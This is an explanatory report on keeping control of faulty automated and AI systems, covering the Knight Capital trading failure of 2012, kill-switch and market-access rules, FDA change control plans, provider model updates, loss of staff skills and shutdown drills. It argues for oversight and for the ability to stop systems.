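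Overlays can cause errors when people forget to remove them. Suppose the developers later retrain the model on data that include the extra defaults, and it correctly predicts 11% for the same applicants. If the overlay is still running, the bank will treat them as a 17% risk. An overlay therefore needs an owner, a written reason and an expiry date.

Operators can restrict a faulty system to the tasks it still does properly. A hospital could let its assistant keep booking appointments while nurses answer questions about medicines, and a bank could let an agent draft refunds but not pay them.

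Retraining a model is too slow for an emergency. Developers need data from the new conditions, which a lender may not have for a year, and someone has to validate the retrained model.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The software followed fixed instructions and was not AI, but it acted on its own and much faster than anyone could check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, investigated, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

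The fault was years old. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had a counter that made it stop sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. On 27 July its technicians began installing new code on eight servers in stages. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the on–off setting that had once activated Power Peg. One technician missed the eighth server. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. Installing the code in stages didn't reveal it either, probably because the orders that used the setting only began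 to arrive on 1 August.

At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the order software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

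Engineers searched for the fault while the software stayed connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors paid or received distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

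Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders in about a second, and even a limit of $100 million would have stopped them in about 40 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies.

The engineers tried to repair the system before they disconnected it, although they needed much less information to justify disconnecting. Let *p* be the probability that a system has a serious fault, *H* the harm per minute if it does, and *C* the cost per minute of stopping it. Stopping is worthwhile when:

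*p* × *H* > *C*

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If disconnecting had cost it $100,000 a minute in lost business, it should have disconnected as soon as it thought the chance of such a fault was above 1%. A hospital that suspects its deterioration alert is faulty may need stronger evidence before switching it off, since doing so could delay help for a patient. A ward that has kept good manual charts can switch off earlier, because the charts reduce the harm from losing the alert.

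A shutdown does not undo what the system has already done. Knight still had to sell its unwanted shares, and a switch that blocked every order would have blocked those sales too. When a kill switch stops an AI agent, someone likewise has to find the tasks it left half finished, such as an appointment it had cancelled but not yet rebooked.

### Shutdown rules for trading software

Knight's failure happened under a rule meant to prevent it. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and its last requirements took effect in November 2011. Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes or duplicates. They must review these controls at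 least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but did not certify that it complied.

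Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, which was still in the federal code in July 2026 (eCFR, *Title 17*, 2026). The rule does not mention a kill switch by name, but the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The EU requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Another article requires alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

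Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the software would have sent new ones and had already made millions of trades. A firm needs the preset limits that the American rule requires as well as the EU's emergency control.

The *Response to Consultation* from EthicAI, a British firm that assesses how organisations govern AI, suggests making a named person accountable for each class of action an AI agent can take, such as refunds or account closures. When an agent makes mistakes quickly, staff should be able to find out within minutes who is responsible for that kind of action. The firm also suggests that organisations work out beforehand how the effects of a wrong action could spread through connected systems. For example, if an agent closes an account by mistake, another program may cancel the customer's direct debits before anyone reopens it.

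### The FDA's plans for approved updates

A manufacturer of medical software may know how to correct a fault but still need permission to release the correction. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. The review often takes months, during which hospitals continue to use the older version.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

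- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

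The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

An authorised alert for deterioration in adults on hospital wards might, for example, have a plan that allows the company to retrain the model each year on the same kinds of data. The new version would have to detect at least 80% of deteriorating patients, overall and in every age group, without raising more false alarms than the current version.

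| Proposed change | Result | Permitted under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on last year's adult patients | Detects 84% overall and at least 80% in every age group, with no more false alarms | Yes |
| Retrain on last year's adult patients | Detects 84% overall but only 71% of those over 80 | No, it fails the protocol |
| Extend the alert to children | Detects 90% of deteriorating children | No, the company needs a new submission |

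The third change would fail no matter how good the results were, because the FDA authorised the device for adults and has never assessed the tests for children. The company couldn't avoid this by rewriting the plan, since a significant change to it also needs FDA approval.

These plans have the advantage of making the company set its pass marks before it sees the results. But a version that passes the company's tests may still do badly in a particular hospital, as the Epic sepsis model did in Michigan. A careful hospital would run each major update with the alerts off before relying on it.

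The FDA had listed more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, but probably only dozens had an authorised plan for future changes. Under a similar provision in the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system do not require a new conformity assessment if the provider specified them at the first one.

### When the provider changes the model

A change control plan gives the manufacturer more freedom to make updates, but the hospital may have no say in when they arrive. Banks are in the same position with much of the AI they buy. A bank can keep the old version of a credit model it built itself and return to it, but if it uses a provider's model over the internet, it can use only the versions the provider still offers.

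A bank may not know that an AI product it uses has changed. UK Finance's *Response to FSB Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI inside products that firms did not buy as AI, such as a new summary feature in a document system. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks and other financial firms, says firms often have limited visibility of changes to such products. It argues that the Financial Stability Board's practices for bought-in AI work only if providers cooperate. UK Finance has an interest in keeping its members' duties light, but banks do need to know about a change before they can test it.

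The Financial Stability Board describes some large banks that check their providers' release notes for AI features nobody at the bank has approved. These banks also require providers by contract to announce changes. Notice doesn't help much if the new version replaces the old one the next day. A stronger contract would give the bank several weeks to run both versions on the same cases, and the right to keep the old one for some months. The provider will still retire the old version eventually, and small banks and hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. A deployer can avoid forced updates by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it then has to maintain and secure the model itself.

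Deployers can also test for unannounced changes. A bank might send its claims assistant the same 200 invented files every night and find that four or five answers usually differ from the previous night's. If 30 differ one night, something has probably changed, and the bank can pause the assistant while it asks the provider.

A faulty update from a popular provider would affect many organisations at once. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* warns the Financial Stability Board about this and compares it to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a defective file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in banks and hospitals. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and customers spent days recovering.

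AI Standards Lab would rely less on tests before release and more on gradual rollout, with caps on transactions and automatic cut-offs. If a provider updates 1% of its customers first, the other 99% can avoid a fault that shows up quickly.

### Can people still do the work?

The Financial Stability Board's June draft advises firms to plan for the loss of an AI provider in important uses. The plan may include another provider or "the ability to continue providing a given AI-enabled service manually". AI Standards Lab and EthicAI replied that people who have worked with AI for years may no longer have that ability.

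AI Standards Lab had mostly evidence from outside finance to draw on. It relies chiefly on a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination, and used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

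| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer people per 1,000.

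But the study was observational, not randomized, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. In trials, such software usually raises the detection rate, yet here the rate with AI was also lower than the original rate without it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain both declines.

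Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI. The comparison ended after three months, so it can't show whether the rate recovered or kept falling. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it, then have both groups examine patients unaided regularly for a year or more.

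AI Standards Lab also cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. This is a reason to worry about oversight, but the survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether people could still work unaided. AI Standards Lab goes too far in concluding that manual fallback "degrades as a direct function" of adopting AI. Its more modest request, that firms demonstrate their fallback instead of assuming it exists, makes sense even if the Polish result has another cause.

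Skills could also disappear without anyone forgetting them. AI Standards Lab warns that if AI takes over the routine analysis that junior staff used to do, fewer of them will become the senior people who could oversee a system or replace it. Each year, the bank would have fewer underwriters who had ever worked without the software.

Even skilled staff may be too few to handle the work during an outage. For example, a bank with 25 underwriters who need 20 minutes for each loan application could decide 600 a day. If it received 2,000 a day, a three-day outage would leave 4,200 applicants waiting. The bank should decide beforehand who goes first, perhaps people who are about to lose a house purchase, and tell the others how long they will wait.

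EthicAI warns that firms which rely on the same providers and tools may lose their manual skills at the same time, and then all need them when one provider fails. A bank that plans to hire temporary staff or switch providers may find other banks trying to do the same, and the second provider may not have enough spare capacity.

The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary, so a supervisor that wanted proof of a working fallback would have to ask for it under its own rules.

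### What a shutdown drill could measure

EthicAI proposes regular "AI-off" drills for critical work, a register of tasks that depend on AI, and checks on whether staff have kept their skills. A drill can measure how fast an organisation stops a faulty system and how well people do the work afterwards.

A bank could plant a fault in a copy of its payment agent and time how long it takes to correct or stop it. In this example, the agent takes 40,000 actions a day, or about 28 a minute, and the fault makes one in ten of them harmful.

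| Stage | First drill | After naming a duty manager who may stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| From the fault to the first alarm | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| From the alarm to the decision to stop | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| From the decision to the agent's last action | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Harmful actions | About 83 | About 47 |

In the first drill, finding someone willing to make the decision took half the time. A faster switch would have saved at most three minutes. The next improvement should be a better alarm, because the agent now does most of its harm before anyone notices.

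Staff should not know the date of the drill, and it should sometimes take place at night or when the engineer who knows the system best is on holiday. Knight had enough engineers that morning but had not given them a procedure to follow.

For the second measurement, the bank could have its underwriters decide applications without the software for a day and count how many they finish. To check accuracy, it could mix in 100 past applications it had approved, compare the underwriters' decisions with whether the borrowers repaid, and repeat the test each year with similar files. The underwriters should use the real fallback, including the paper forms or older scorecard, because they may find problems such as a scorecard that hasn't been updated for three years.

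A hospital could test how nurses manage without a useful alert by hiding it from those on one ward, who would work from their charts while the software kept running. Switching the alert off would be unsafe, so a doctor who is not treating those patients would watch the hidden alerts and step in if someone was in danger. Afterwards the hospital could count the deteriorating patients whom the software flagged and the nurses missed, and those whom the nurses noticed first.

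Small drills won't detect a modest loss of skill. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It could pool results with other hospitals or use recorded examinations in which experts have already marked every growth. With recordings, all the doctors would see the same cases and the hospital would need fewer cases, but finding a growth in a recording is easier than steering the camera to it.

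Drills can themselves do damage. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery test. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not examine whether its systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. A drill should therefore include the return to normal, with a second person confirming that every server runs the right software version and uses live data before the system makes another decision.
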